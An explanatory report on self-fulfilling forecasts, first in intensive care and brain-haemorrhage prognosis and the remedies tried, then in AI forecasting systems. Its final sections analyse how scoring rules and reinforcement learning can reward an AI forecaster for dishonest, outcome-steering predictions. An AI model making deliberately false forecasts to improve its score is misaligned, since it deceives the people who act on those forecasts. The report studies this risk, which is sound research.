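A naviHealth spokesperson told STAT that the database behind nH Predict includes other Medicare Advantage members. The company would not give further details, so it isn't known whether the database includes stays that nH Predict's own forecasts had shortened. If it does, the forecasts could get shorter over time even if patients' needs stayed the same. Suppose ten patients each have a forecast of 17 days. Nine leave when payment stops on day 17 and one returns to hospital on day 5. The average stay is 15.8 days, so a model retrained on these patients would predict 15.8 days for the next ten. If the same thing happens to them, the next forecast is 14.7 days. Payment rules limit how long patients stay but set no minimum, so errors accumulate toward shorter forecasts.

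De-Arteaga and Elmer (2022), in *Self-fulfilling prophecies and machine learning in resuscitation science*, reviewed research on emergency and intensive care and described four ways self-fulfilling prophecies can arise. A model can learn doctors' mistaken beliefs from records that don't account for treatment decisions. Doctors and a model can reinforce each other's pessimism. A model can introduce a new error that doctors then act on. A decision that was right when doctors made it can also become a self-fulfilling prophecy once treatment improves. De-Arteaga and Elmer selected the studies by expert judgement and did not estimate how often these problems occur.

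The second route is the easiest to underestimate, because every step can look like an improvement. Suppose a group of coma patients would have a 20% chance of recovery if doctors kept treating them all. When the forecast is 20%, doctors withdraw life support from 50% of the group, and they withdraw it from another 2% of the group for each percentage point the forecast falls below 20%. Withdrawals are unrelated to who would have recovered. Each year, analysts retrain the model on the latest outcomes.

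| Version of the model | Forecast chance of recovery | Patients who have life support withdrawn | Patients who recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Second | 10% | 70% | 6% |
| Third | 6% | 78% | 4.4% |
| Fourth | 4.4% | 81% | 3.8% |
| After many rounds | 3.3% | 83% | 3.3% |

The gap between forecast and outcome shrinks from 10 percentage points to 4, then 1.6, then 0.6. The model looks better calibrated to the analysts every year, while the number of patients in every hundred who die but could have recovered rises from 10 to almost 17. Eventually the forecast matches the outcomes it produces. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining leads to a stable model of this kind when people respond gradually. This happens without a programming mistake in any version of the model, and it doesn't require doctors to follow the model blindly.

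The fourth route can begin with a forecast that was accurate when it was made. For example, the ICH Score's original death rates for brain haemorrhage were too high for many patients treated after 2010. A doctor who stopped treatment because of the old rates could make the outdated forecast come true. If the patient's record were then used to build the next model, it would help keep that model's predicted death rates close to the old ones.

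Hospital records can also be more misleading than a lender's. *When Predictions Shape Reality* distinguishes decisions that determine which cases enter the data from decisions that change the outcomes in the data. A bank that refuses a loan can see that it has no record of whether the applicant would have repaid it. But when a doctor withdraws life support, the database records a death, so the data looks complete.

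Retraining can also do harm when a forecast has worked as intended. In the earlier example of hospital readmissions, extra help brought the high-risk patients' rate down to that of the low-risk patients. A model retrained on data from those patients would no longer flag similar patients as high-risk. If staff then stopped helping them, readmissions would rise, and the next version would flag them again. The hospital would alternate between helping and neglecting these patients, each time based on the most recent data. However, the drop in accuracy that prompted the first retraining could equally have come from an ageing population or a new disease, and retraining would then have been the right response. Outcome figures alone are not enough to tell whether a model is out of date or its warnings prevented what it predicted.

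## Which remedies changed practice or outcomes

Retraining a model on recent patients can entrench a self-fulfilling forecast, so doctors and researchers have tried other remedies. A remedy can improve the measurement, the decision or the patient's outcome, but improving one doesn't necessarily improve the others. A hospital could adopt a much more accurate test and still withdraw life support from the same patients on the same day. Some of the best evidence of fewer deaths comes from a hospital that tried to improve treatment without changing its forecasts.

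### Waiting before deciding

The simplest remedy is to wait. The European guideline, last updated in 2025, advises doctors to wait at least 72 hours after cardiac arrest before concluding that a comatose patient has a poor prognosis. American, Canadian and Australian guidelines also advise delay (Smith, Douglass and colleagues, 2026, *Implementation of locally processed neuron-specific enolase is associated with improved guideline-concordant neuroprognostication*). The wait lets sedatives wear off and gives patients with milder injuries time to wake up.

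Waiting improves the measurement. In the German patients who stayed on life support, the false-positive rate for missing reflexes fell from 17% in the first week to 3% by the end of the second. But doctors often decide sooner than the guidelines advise. Lopes, Martins and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of the 2021 European Resuscitation Council-European Society of Intensive Care Medicine*, reviewed 301 comatose patients in one Portuguese intensive care unit. Before the 2021 version of the European guideline, doctors withdrew life support from 78 of 200 patients, and from 41 of those 78 (53%) within 72 hours. Afterwards, they withdrew it from 33 of 101, and from 17 of those 33 (52%) within 72 hours.

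Lopes and colleagues also report that care complied with the 72-hour rule for 80% of patients before the guideline and 84% after it. These figures look better because they count every patient who never had treatment withdrawn as compliant. However, some of the early withdrawals were probably legitimate. The rule concerns forecasts about the brain, and the researchers do not report how many of these patients had failing organs or had refused such treatment in advance.

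Smith and colleagues looked only at withdrawals of treatment for neurological reasons at a hospital in Adelaide, Australia, and found fewer early decisions. Within 72 hours of admission to intensive care, doctors had concluded that 16 of 68 patients (24%) had a poor prognosis. Nine of the 16 lacked the two bad signs that the European guideline requires. A few of these decisions may have met the 72-hour rule, because patients from remote areas can reach the unit long after their cardiac arrest.

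The timing of decisions barely changed in either hospital, so neither study can show whether waiting saves lives. The main evidence is still the matched comparison from the ROC PRIMED trial, in which 16% of patients similar to those whose life-sustaining treatment was withdrawn early left hospital in good condition.

The 2015 American guideline for brain haemorrhage encouraged aggressive early care and advised doctors to postpone new do-not-resuscitate orders until the second full day in hospital. The five hospitals studied by Morgenstern and colleagues went further by giving at least five days of full treatment, and had far fewer deaths than predicted. But the study had no control group, and even at these hospitals more than a third of otherwise suitable patients had such an order before the fifth day.

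Waiting uses intensive care beds and prolongs dying for patients whom no treatment can save. It also leaves some patients alive in a condition they would have refused. Among the German patients, for every four who could walk unaided after a year, about three others were alive with worse disability. A family that knows the patient would have hated such a life has a good reason not to wait, and a strict rule to wait would override that reason.

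### Requiring more than one bad sign

Since 2021 the European guideline has also required at least two bad signs before doctors forecast a poor outcome. This rule produced almost no visible errors among the Korean and Italian patients who stayed on treatment. But it can protect patients only if doctors do the tests and keep treating those with fewer than two bad signs.

In the Portuguese unit, the guideline and a new hospital protocol clearly changed only one of the recommended steps. Doctors measured the blood protein NSE in 1% of patients before the guideline and 35% after it. They used EEGs and brain scans about as often as before, and the share of patients who had at least two kinds of test rose only from 61% to 64%. After three days, only about half of the patients still responded so poorly to pain that they needed a formal prognosis, so full compliance would not require testing everyone.

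Six-month mortality was 56% before the guideline and 49% after it. With so few patients, the true change could be anything from a fall of 19 percentage points to a rise of 4. The share of patients who left intensive care in good neurological condition fell from 48% to 44%, which could also be due to chance.

The abstract of the Portuguese study links closer adherence to the guideline with lower mortality, but in the data the median adherence score, on a seven-point scale, was 4 for patients who died and 3 for those who survived. Patients who wake up quickly need few tests, as Lopes and colleagues point out, so the most thoroughly tested patients are also the most severely injured. The higher score among patients who died therefore doesn't mean that following the guideline harms anyone.

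The Adelaide study had a more encouraging result. Until August 2024, NSE results there came back too late to be useful. The hospital then began processing the samples itself, with results in two hours, and encouraged doctors to use the test without requiring it. Smith and colleagues compared 39 patients who had life support withdrawn before the change with 30 who had it withdrawn after. The share with at least two bad signs on record rose from 36% to 63% (95% confidence interval for the increase, 4 to 47 percentage points). The median time until doctors judged the prognosis to be poor was about the same before (87 hours) and after (88 hours), so the faster test did not speed up decisions, which had been one of the risks.

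It's less clear that the test changed any decisions. The share could have risen because doctors kept treating patients who had only one bad sign, as the guideline intends. It could also have risen because doctors withdrew treatment from the same kinds of patients as before but now had one more bad result on file. Adding the test could have raised the share in this way without changing any decisions, since NSE was above the cut-off in 26 of the 28 patients tested. The study included only patients whose treatment ended, so it could not count anyone kept on life support because of the rule.

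Judging by the dates, doctors withdrew life support for neurological reasons about 1.3 times a month before the change and 1.5 times a month after it, so there is no sign that they did so less often overall. Withdrawals without two bad signs fell from about 0.8 to 0.55 a month. This is weak evidence, because the numbers are small and the report does not give the number of cardiac arrest admissions in each period.

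Even with the faster test, doctors withdrew life support from 11 of the 30 patients without finding two bad signs. Seven of the 11 had a high NSE level and nothing else that met the guideline's criteria. Doctors also ordered EEGs and scans slightly less often than before. The drop may be due to chance, but an NSE test costs about 22 Australian dollars, compared with 188 for an EEG and 379 for a CT scan, so a busy hospital could be tempted to replace the other tests with it.

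The two-sign rule also leaves many families without an answer. Lopes and colleagues cite a study of 28 European hospitals in which every patient the rule flagged had a poor outcome, but half of all patients fell into an indeterminate group. *Early Prediction of Neurological Outcome After Cardiac Arrest* (Moseby-Knappe, Westhall and colleagues, 2026) explains that the 2025 European guideline adds signs of a likely good outcome to shrink this group. This could protect patients more than adding another sign of a poor outcome would, because most of the estimated missed recoveries are among people with inconclusive results.

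### Changing the care instead of the forecast

In 2015, Salford Royal Hospital, near Manchester, introduced a bundle of care for brain haemorrhage called ABC-ICH. It set targets for quickly reversing blood-thinning drugs and lowering blood pressure, and included a pathway for referring patients to neurosurgeons. The hospital did not design the bundle to change how doctors forecast outcomes or when they wrote do-not-resuscitate orders.

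Minhas, Sammut-Powell and colleagues (2021), in *Are do-not-resuscitate orders associated with limitations of care beyond their intended purpose*, report what happened to 860 patients.

| | Two years before the bundle | Year of introduction | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 353 | 265 | 242 |
| Do-not-resuscitate order within 24 hours | 27.5% | 17.7% | 16.1% |
| Critical care within 72 hours | 18.4% | 28.7% | 29.8% |
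| Median time to reach the blood-pressure target | 12 hours | 4 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Death within 30 days | 28.0% | 21.5% | 15.7% |

The project's main analysis used mediation analysis, which divides an effect among the intermediate changes that might have produced it. It attributed 52.8% of the improvement in survival to fewer early do-not-resuscitate orders and 11.1% to more admissions to critical care.

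Resuscitation can't explain the fall in deaths. Staff called the cardiac arrest team to these patients five times during and after the introduction of the bundle, and only one call led to a resuscitation. That patient had pulled out a breathing tube, and survived. If patients in the final year had died at the old rate, about 30 more would have died, and resuscitation prevented at most one of those deaths.

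The orders must therefore have affected outcomes by changing other care, or have reflected differences in that care. Under Salford's policy, an order applied only to resuscitation and was not supposed to affect other treatment. But after adjustment for age, the size of the haemorrhage and other measures of severity, patients with an early order had 93% lower odds of entering critical care. Their odds of starting palliative care within three days were almost nine times as high. Doctors lowered their blood pressure and reversed their blood thinners about as quickly as for other patients, so patients with early orders did not receive less of every kind of treatment.

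52.8% is probably too high if it means that the orders themselves caused the deaths. Mortality fell by 12.3 percentage points, and 52.8% of that is 6.5 points. Early orders fell by 11.4 points. On this rough calculation, more than half of the patients who no longer received an order would have to have survived for that reason. In the Swedish study by Brizzi and colleagues, 61% of patients with an early order died within a month, so removing the order would have had to prevent nearly all such deaths. More plausibly, doctors became more active in general, which reduced the number of orders and also helped patients who would never have had one. Hemphill had suggested the same about hospitals that write many orders.

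Some of the improvement may also have had causes other than the bundle. Patients in the final year were healthier before their haemorrhage, with 3% severely disabled, compared with 8% earlier. They also arrived later, at a median of 5.8 hours after symptoms began instead of 2.8, and people who reach hospital late have already survived the most dangerous hours. But their haemorrhages were no smaller, and the odds of an early order were still halved after adjustment for such differences. Other projects at the hospital could also have contributed.

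Opponents of delaying these orders worry about violent and pointless resuscitation attempts on dying patients. The Salford records are reassuring on this point, but they contain no data on disability after the first month. If most of the extra survivors needed constant care, some patients and families would not consider the lower death rate an improvement.

### Separating the forecaster from the decision

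The doctor who forecasts a patient's outcome often also advises the family on treatment. The STEPCARE trial separates these two jobs. The George Institute's *STEPCARE* (2026) describes it as the largest trial so far of intensive care after cardiac arrest. It randomly assigns patients to deep or minimal sedation, to fever control with or without a cooling device, and to a higher or lower blood-pressure target. The planned total is 3,500 patients.

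*Fever management with or without a temperature control device* (Holgersson, Niemelä and colleagues, 2025) sets out a protocol in which an experienced physician gives a prognosis for each patient still unconscious in intensive care after 72 hours. This physician does not know which treatments the patient was assigned and makes no recommendation about withdrawing life support. The treating doctors make that decision, but they must wait for the prognosis before withdrawing treatment on the grounds that they expect a poor neurological outcome. They can withdraw it earlier only for other reasons, such as irreversible failure of several organs or the discovery that the patient had refused such care in advance.

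This arrangement mainly protects the comparison between treatments. Doctors who believe that cooling devices protect the brain might give up sooner on patients who were not assigned one, and the resulting deaths would seem to prove them right. An assessor who doesn't know which patients had the device can't make that mistake. But the assessor sees the patient's test results, and the treating doctors receive the prognosis. If the tests wrongly point to a poor outcome, the patient can still die after life support is withdrawn, and the forecast will be counted as correct.

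The sedation part of the trial is more exposed to this problem. *Continuous deep sedation versus minimal sedation after cardiac arrest and resuscitation (SED-CARE)* (Ceric, Dankiewicz and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that sedation can make patients look worse than they are and so lead doctors to withdraw life support too early. The protocol therefore requires the assessor to wait until any sedatives have worn off. If this precaution failed, deep sedation could raise mortality without causing any brain injury. The trial is designed to detect a difference in mortality of 5.6 percentage points, with 1,750 patients in each group. Mistakenly withdrawing life support from 98 patients in the deep sedation group who would otherwise have survived would produce that difference.

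Random assignment to deep sedation also allows a check that does not require knowing who would have recovered. The two groups should start with about the same amount of brain damage. If almost flat EEGs are then more common in the deeply sedated group, sedation must have caused the excess, either by changing the recording or by affecting the brain itself. Withdrawing treatment cannot hide this difference if doctors record the EEGs before anyone decides to stop treatment.

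STEPCARE may also help shorten the 72-hour wait. Moseby-Knappe and colleagues run a part of it called EARLY-NEURO, which tests whether doctors could forecast outcomes after only 24 hours. They argue that the wait was needed partly because hospitals used to cool patients and sedate them heavily, which is now less common. An earlier forecast could spare some patients days of useless treatment and identify people with good prospects before anyone gives up on them.

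Moseby-Knappe and colleagues' main hypothesis is that no patient with two of three bad signs at 24 hours will have a good outcome. The signs are a highly malignant EEG, extensive damage on a CT scan, and a high blood level of neurofilament light, a protein that injured nerve cells release. Self-fulfilment makes such a hypothesis easy to confirm, because treating doctors can see the local EEG and CT results and may use them when they decide on withdrawing life support after 72 hours. A patient whom the early signs wrongly flagged may therefore die anyway. The researchers concede that they cannot rule this out.

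The blood test offers some protection because the laboratory freezes the samples and measures neurofilament light only after the trial ends, so no doctor can act on the result. The researchers expect that nobody with a bad result on any of the guideline's tests will have a normal level of the protein. If some patients who died after withdrawal had normal levels, that would be a sign of error in a group whose errors usually stay hidden. A high level would be weaker evidence that withdrawal was right, since the cut-off comes from earlier trials in which withdrawal may also have hidden errors.

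STEPCARE has not yet published results, and its last six-month follow-ups were due around the end of 2026. The results will not show whether a separate assessor prevents mistaken withdrawals of treatment, because every patient in the trial who needs a prognosis gets one from such an assessor. Testing that would require assigning some patients or hospitals to the usual arrangement.

### Repairing the data

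Researchers can also try to keep self-fulfilling outcomes out of the data they use to build forecasts. Mertens and colleagues recommend training new models only on patients whose care was not influenced by existing tests, and clearly labelling any model that breaks this rule. Researchers comparing a new test with an old one should also use an estimate of the old test's error rate that accounts for withdrawal, instead of treating the recorded rate as correct.

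Excluding these patients can remove most of the data and distort the rest. At the American centre where 1,431 patients died with their potential for recovery unknown, dropping them would leave 960 patients, of whom 620 (65%) left hospital conscious. A model built on those 960 would start from a recovery rate that is probably far too high for the excluded patients. Mertens and colleagues suggest using data from countries where life support is rarely withdrawn, but warn that outcomes there may be worse for other reasons, such as overstretched intensive care or half-hearted attempts at resuscitation.

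The best-known attempt to repair a forecast in this way is the max-ICH score for brain haemorrhage, which German researchers published in 2017. They built it from patients who had no early limits on their care, to predict outcomes under full treatment. It uses finer categories of age and stroke severity than the original ICH Score and also accounts for blood-thinning drugs.

Such a score may be too optimistic, depending on why doctors limited care for the excluded patients. If they did so because of age and stroke severity, the score can account for this because it includes both. If they did so because of something nobody recorded, such as frailty, the score will overestimate frail patients' chances of recovery. A score can therefore correct for only part of the inflated recovery rate that Healy and colleagues found when they left such patients out of their simulations.

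A more general solution is to predict the outcome under a stated treatment. An ordinary forecast mixes the patient's condition with the doctors' habits:

overall chance of recovery = (share treated × chance if treated) + (share not treated × chance if not treated)

For the invented coma patients with the bad sign, this is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 0% = 2%. The 2% figure is correct for the hospital but useless for deciding whether to continue treatment, because it already assumes that doctors will usually stop. A forecast under stated treatments would give the family both numbers, 20% if treatment continues and 0% if it stops. In the radiotherapy example, it would have shown the centre that it was about to withdraw treatment from the only patients who benefited.

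Estimating both numbers has the same limits as matching, because it depends on having similar patients who received each treatment and a record of why they received it. A randomised trial can overcome these limits for treatments such as sedation, but forecasts of what would happen if life support continued must rely on data from patients whom someone chose to keep treating.

These methods can make a forecast less pessimistic, as the time-to-awakening model by Elmer and colleagues did. If the adjustment is right, the new forecast is more accurate, but that is not evidence that doctors who see it make better decisions or that more of their patients recover.

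### Judging a forecast by what happens to patients

The most direct test is a randomised trial in which only some caregivers see the forecast, as van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend. In such a trial, deaths caused by the forecast count against it instead of confirming it, so self-fulfilment can't make a harmful forecast look good. A trial can also show that a forecast makes no difference. In SUPPORT, survival estimates left treatment almost unchanged, which no measure of the model's accuracy could have revealed.

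The main obstacle to testing whether a better forecast reduces deaths is the number of patients required. STEPCARE's planners calculated that they needed 3,278 patients, before allowing for dropouts, for a 90% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 60% to 54.4%. A better forecast would probably have a smaller effect, because it can help only patients whose treatment it changes. A trial would need roughly 25,000 patients to have the same chance of detecting a difference of 2 percentage points, and more if it randomised doctors or whole hospitals. The model might be out of date by the time such a trial finished.

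A trial's result also depends on which outcome it measures. If it counts only deaths, a forecast that discourages withdrawing treatment can look beneficial even if most of the additional survivors are in a condition they would have refused. If it counts severe disability and death together as a poor outcome, as many cardiac arrest studies do, withdrawing treatment from someone who would have lived with severe disability makes no difference to the result. STEPCARE's main outcome is death, but it also measures disability and records survivors' ratings of their own health. These measures add information about how survivors live, but they can't show whether the patients who died would have accepted such lives.

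Smaller trials could measure decisions instead, such as how often doctors withdraw life support before 72 hours or without two signs of a poor prognosis. Decisions are quicker to measure than outcomes, and a forecast affects them more directly. But fewer early withdrawals would count as a benefit only if some of the patients recovered well enough by their own standards, so these trials would still have to follow patients for months.

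| Remedy | Evidence so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting at least 72 hours after cardiac arrest | Later tests give fewer false positives, but about half of withdrawals in the Portuguese unit came earlier | No trial of its effect on survival; prolongs treatment for some patients who will die or would refuse to live with severe disability |
| Delaying do-not-resuscitate orders after brain haemorrhage | 20% of patients died at hospitals offering five days of full treatment, against a predicted 50% | No control group, and many survivors were seriously disabled |
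| Requiring two bad signs | Almost no visible errors; with faster NSE results, the share of withdrawals that met the rule rose from 36% to 63% | Leaves about half of patients without a clear prognosis; no proof that it prevented mistaken withdrawals |
| Improving care for brain haemorrhage (ABC-ICH) | Deaths within 30 days fell from 28% to 16%, and early do-not-resuscitate orders from 27.5% to 16% | One hospital, changing patients and no data on disability |
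| Separating the assessor from the decision | In use in STEPCARE, which has no results yet | Protects the comparison of treatments, but a wrong prognosis can still lead to death |
| Building forecasts on fully treated patients, or for a stated treatment | Forecasts become less pessimistic | Unrecorded reasons for withdrawal can make them too optimistic; effect on patients unknown |
| Testing forecasts in trials by patients' outcomes | SUPPORT showed that its forecasts barely changed care | May need tens of thousands of patients, and the result depends on which outcomes count as good |

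## AI forecasters: skill, influence on decisions and scoring incentives

The medical forecasts in the previous sections each concerned one kind of patient and a few outcomes, but general-purpose AI forecasters can make predictions about many subjects. Most of them run a language model such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a "scaffold", a program that takes the model through a long research process and combines the results.

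Scott Alexander tried an AI forecaster in July 2026 for his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Some philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections such as colds, and he asked FutureSearch's system how likely the US rate of these infections was to halve by 2040. The system answered 7% and cited 212 sources, which took five minutes and cost $8. Its reasons included that more than 200 viruses cause colds and that little time was left for clinical trials. A system from a rival company, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster (someone with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) gave 5% to 10%.

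The three answers agree, but nobody can check them until 2040. By then the 7% may have fulfilled itself, if it discouraged enough donors.

### How good the forecasts are

Metaculus, a website where people and programs forecast events, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the bots trailed the professionals by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one in summer 2026 about 94% of the time.

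The tie with the professionals holds only for the best bots. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, and four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. A company that buys an AI forecaster without checking its record could therefore get forecasts much worse than a professional's.

AI systems also did well in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in late August, with the contest still running, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first. In early July, forecasters on Metaculus had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning. But each cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a great deal. De Neufville compares such contests to exhibition matches, although he works with Preseen and thinks AI forecasters are now close to the best humans.

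A third comparison comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026). ForecastBench's questions are either generated automatically from data such as share prices or taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall, and one, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above their median forecast on the market questions. However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to extrapolate statistically to compare superforecasters with newer systems.

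In *Not So Fast*, the forecasting company Good Judgment disputes the claim that language models have reached parity with superforecasters. In its client work, which it admits is a small sample, language models have not equalled its superforecasters. It also argues that an AI anchored to market prices will move whenever the market does, even when the market is overreacting. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, and one of its arguments, that the Metaculus professionals always win by a large margin, is out of date. Its point about market prices is more serious, because a system that mostly repeats the market price can score well without adding much information.

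All these contests measure skill at predicting events that the forecasts hardly affect. A bot's tournament forecast is unlikely to change who wins an election in Nepal, for example. A system could match the professionals on such questions and still be badly wrong about a project whose funding depends on its forecast.

### Who acts on them

Investors are the best-documented users. South Park Commons, which backs Preseen, reports pilots at a global financial data and media company, a large asset manager and some of the world's largest hedge funds. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, and another said his was beating the stock market by 25%. These accounts come from people with something to sell. If they are true, the forecasts lead directly to action, since every bet is a decision. The bets also move prices that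 other people read as probabilities.

AI forecasts have also entered political debate. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), by a group that surveys political scientists about American democracy, prints them beside forecasts from experts and from people on Metaculus. In July the experts rated US democracy at 60 out of 100. Human forecasters expected the rating to fall to 51 by the end of the year, while systems from FutureSearch and another company, Mantic, both forecast 56. The AI systems also gave a higher probability than the humans did that at least two losing candidates in competitive races would refuse to concede after the midterm elections. A companion page, Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), gives the systems' reasoning. Such forecasts might make it easier for a candidate to refuse, or might lead officials to prepare better, but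 publishing them does not by itself show whether either happened.

Alexander only speculates about how governments will use AI forecasts. He imagines defence analysts citing them in presentations to support one fighter jet over another, but he doubts that politicians will follow forecasts they dislike. He himself discounted forecasts he disliked. FutureSearch gave a 1% chance, and Preseen 2.2%, to a US–China treaty that would slow down AI and verify compliance cryptographically. Alexander, whose movement is putting its money and energy into such a treaty, decided that the question was too unusual for the systems to forecast well and remained hopeful.

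None of these accounts compares decisions made with an AI forecast to similar decisions made without one, so they show that people use the forecasts but not that the forecasts change decisions. Showing that people move their own estimates towards an AI's probability would not be enough either. In SUPPORT, doctors received computed survival estimates and hardly changed their care. A useful experiment would give the forecast to some officials or managers at random, then record how far their estimates moved and what they decided.

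AI forecasters may well influence more decisions in future. Asking human superforecasters can cost tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks, so few institutions do it. At $8 a question, a charity could ask an AI forecaster about every grant. The same system can also answer questions from thousands of organisations, which makes any error in it much more important.

### When several forecasters make the same error

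A government worried about relying on one AI might consult three. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested how much this would help. He asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all older models, to forecast the answers to 568 questions that had already been resolved, without telling them the outcomes. He calculated each forecast's error by subtracting the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from the forecast. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Among human forecasters, the figure is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

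Averaging the predictions of three equally good forecasters cuts the variance of the error by two thirds if their errors are independent, by about half if the errors have a correlation of 0.2, and by only 15% if the correlation is 0.77. All three models also tended to overestimate the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging cannot remove a bias they share.

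The correlation exaggerates how far the models share mistakes, however, because Spiro measured all their errors against the same outcomes. If three models independently and correctly give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads, and it lands heads, all three have an error of −0.5, although none made a mistake. Some of the models may also have seen the answers during training. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as likely cases of this, but leaving them out barely changed the correlation.

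Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people. He took 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and compared the community's forecasts before the launch with its forecasts about three months later. The community had moved slightly towards the models' forecasts, but both were moving towards the truth as news came in. Once Spiro allowed for this, the remaining shift was 2.3% of the distance to the models' forecasts (95% confidence interval −2.7% to 7.3%), so there was no detectable influence.

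That is weak evidence that people resist AI forecasts. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it found. Metaculus forecasters are also far more skilled than most people and were much more accurate than these models, so they had little reason to copy the models' forecasts. Most importantly, the comparison ended in early 2023, before anyone could have consulted the later models whose forecasts Spiro used. Spiro also tested whether people's errors had come to resemble the models' across five subject areas. The resemblance disappeared after ChatGPT's launch, but five data points are too few to support much of a conclusion. The pattern is compatible with his suggestion that the models learned their biases from people.

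### A score that rewards a false extreme

The danger discussed so far is a mistaken forecast that fulfils itself. A predictor that tries to get the best possible score could also make a false forecast deliberately.

Companies and contests usually grade probabilities with a proper scoring rule, such as squared error. Under such a rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome. Suppose a forecaster publicly announces the probability p that a negotiation will succeed. The negotiators try harder when success looks likely, so the true probability becomes 0.2 + 0.6p. The only honest forecast is then p = 0.5, because no other forecast matches the probability it produces.

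| Announced probability of success | Resulting probability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 25% | 35% | 0.24 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 65% | 0.24 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

The honest forecast, 50%, has the worst expected score of all, because exaggeration makes the event easier to predict, as it did with Perdomo and colleagues' coin. For an event with probability q, the expected squared error is q(1 − q), which measures the event's unpredictability, plus the square of the gap between the forecast and q. If the forecaster announces 50%, q is 50% and the expected error is 0.25 + 0 = 0.25. If the forecaster announces 0%, q is 20% and the expected error is 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20.

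The negotiation fails four times in five if the forecaster announces 0% and succeeds four times in five if it announces 100%. Both announcements get the same score, so the score creates no incentive to choose one over the other.

A false forecast can also score best when the forecast has much weaker influence. If announcing p makes the probability 0.1 + 0.2p, the honest forecast is 12.5%, but 0% has the best expected score, although the event then happens one time in ten. Changing the scoring rule doesn't solve the problem either. The logarithmic rule, which corresponds to the usual measure of error in training language models, gives an infinite penalty for announcing 0% when the event happens or 100% when it doesn't. In the negotiation example, 0% and 100% therefore no longer score best, but the forecasts that do are still about 17%, when the true chance is about 30%, and about 83%, when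 it is about 70%.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, proved that this is a general problem. A scoring rule is strictly proper if, when forecasts have no influence, only the honest forecast gets the best expected score. They showed that for every such rule, there is some pattern of influence with exactly one honest forecast and a dishonest one that scores better. This can happen even when each percentage point in the forecast moves the outcome's probability by less than a point. If the pattern of influence is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth patterns, the chance that the best-scoring forecast is honest is zero, leaving aside forecasts that treat some outcome as impossible.

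How dishonest the forecast can be depends on how much it influences the outcome. For yes-or-no questions graded by squared error, the gap between the forecast and the resulting probability is at most the strength of the influence multiplied by the forecast's distance from 50%. If raising the forecast by ten points moves the outcome's probability by one point, the strength is 0.1 and the gap cannot exceed 5 points. At a strength of 0.01, which may be closer to the effect of one forecast among many, the gap cannot exceed half a point. This limit assumes that people respond gradually to the forecast, so it does not cover cases such as a minister who abandons any negotiation with a forecast below 10%.

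For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to an honest one. Under these rules, however, errors at some probabilities affect the score vastly more than errors at others. They compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. A model trained this way might never learn to forecast well near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues also proved that with three or more possible outcomes, no scoring rule can guarantee near-honesty if its designer knows only a limit on how strongly outcomes respond to the forecast.

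They also simulated 948 random patterns of influence on questions with five possible outcomes. On average, the best-scoring forecast was as far from the resulting probabilities as a forecast that shifted 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. The patterns were not based on real decisions, so the result illustrates the incentive but does not show how often AI forecasters act on it.

### Being able to steer and being trained to

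The theorems describe a predictor that accounts for its own influence when maximizing its expected score. A language model may have information that donors read forecasts without tending to exploit it, because that tendency depends on what its training rewarded.

Suppose engineers repeatedly retrain the negotiation forecaster on the latest outcomes, as the analysts did with the coma model. From a starting forecast of 90%, it moves to 74%, 64% and 59%, and eventually settles at 50%, the performatively stable forecast. The forecaster influences events throughout and ends up with the worst score in the table, but each retraining step rewards only a better match to past outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several common training methods lead to honest forecasts for this reason. Prediction markets also produce nearly honest forecasts if each trader is too small to affect the price much.

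Another method is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different answers and training makes the ones that earn the most reward more likely. Suppose the reward is the score on live questions and people act on the answers. A forecaster that starts at 60% will sometimes try 65% and sometimes 55%. Forecasts of 65% score slightly better on average, because they make success more predictable, so training pushes the forecast up until it reaches 100%. A forecaster that starts at 40% ends at 0%. This can happen without the forecaster understanding its influence or intending to use it.

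Training on old questions cannot reward steering in this way, because a forecast made today cannot change an election held last year. The risk grows when developers train on live forecasts that clients use, but it can also arise without further training. If a company runs twenty versions of its forecaster with different clients and keeps the one with the best record, it may select the version whose forecasts did most to make events predictable.

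A forecaster can contribute to a bad outcome even when it has no reward for steering. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, much like the bank in Merton's original account. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each match the actual probability of a run once readers react. A forecaster that adjusts to past outcomes will move to 90% if it starts slightly above 60%, and to 10% if it starts slightly below. Both forecasts are honest and neither results from an attempt to steer, but the bank probably survives at 10% and probably fails at 90%. If a predictor instead chose the honest forecast with the lowest squared error, 10% and 90% would tie.

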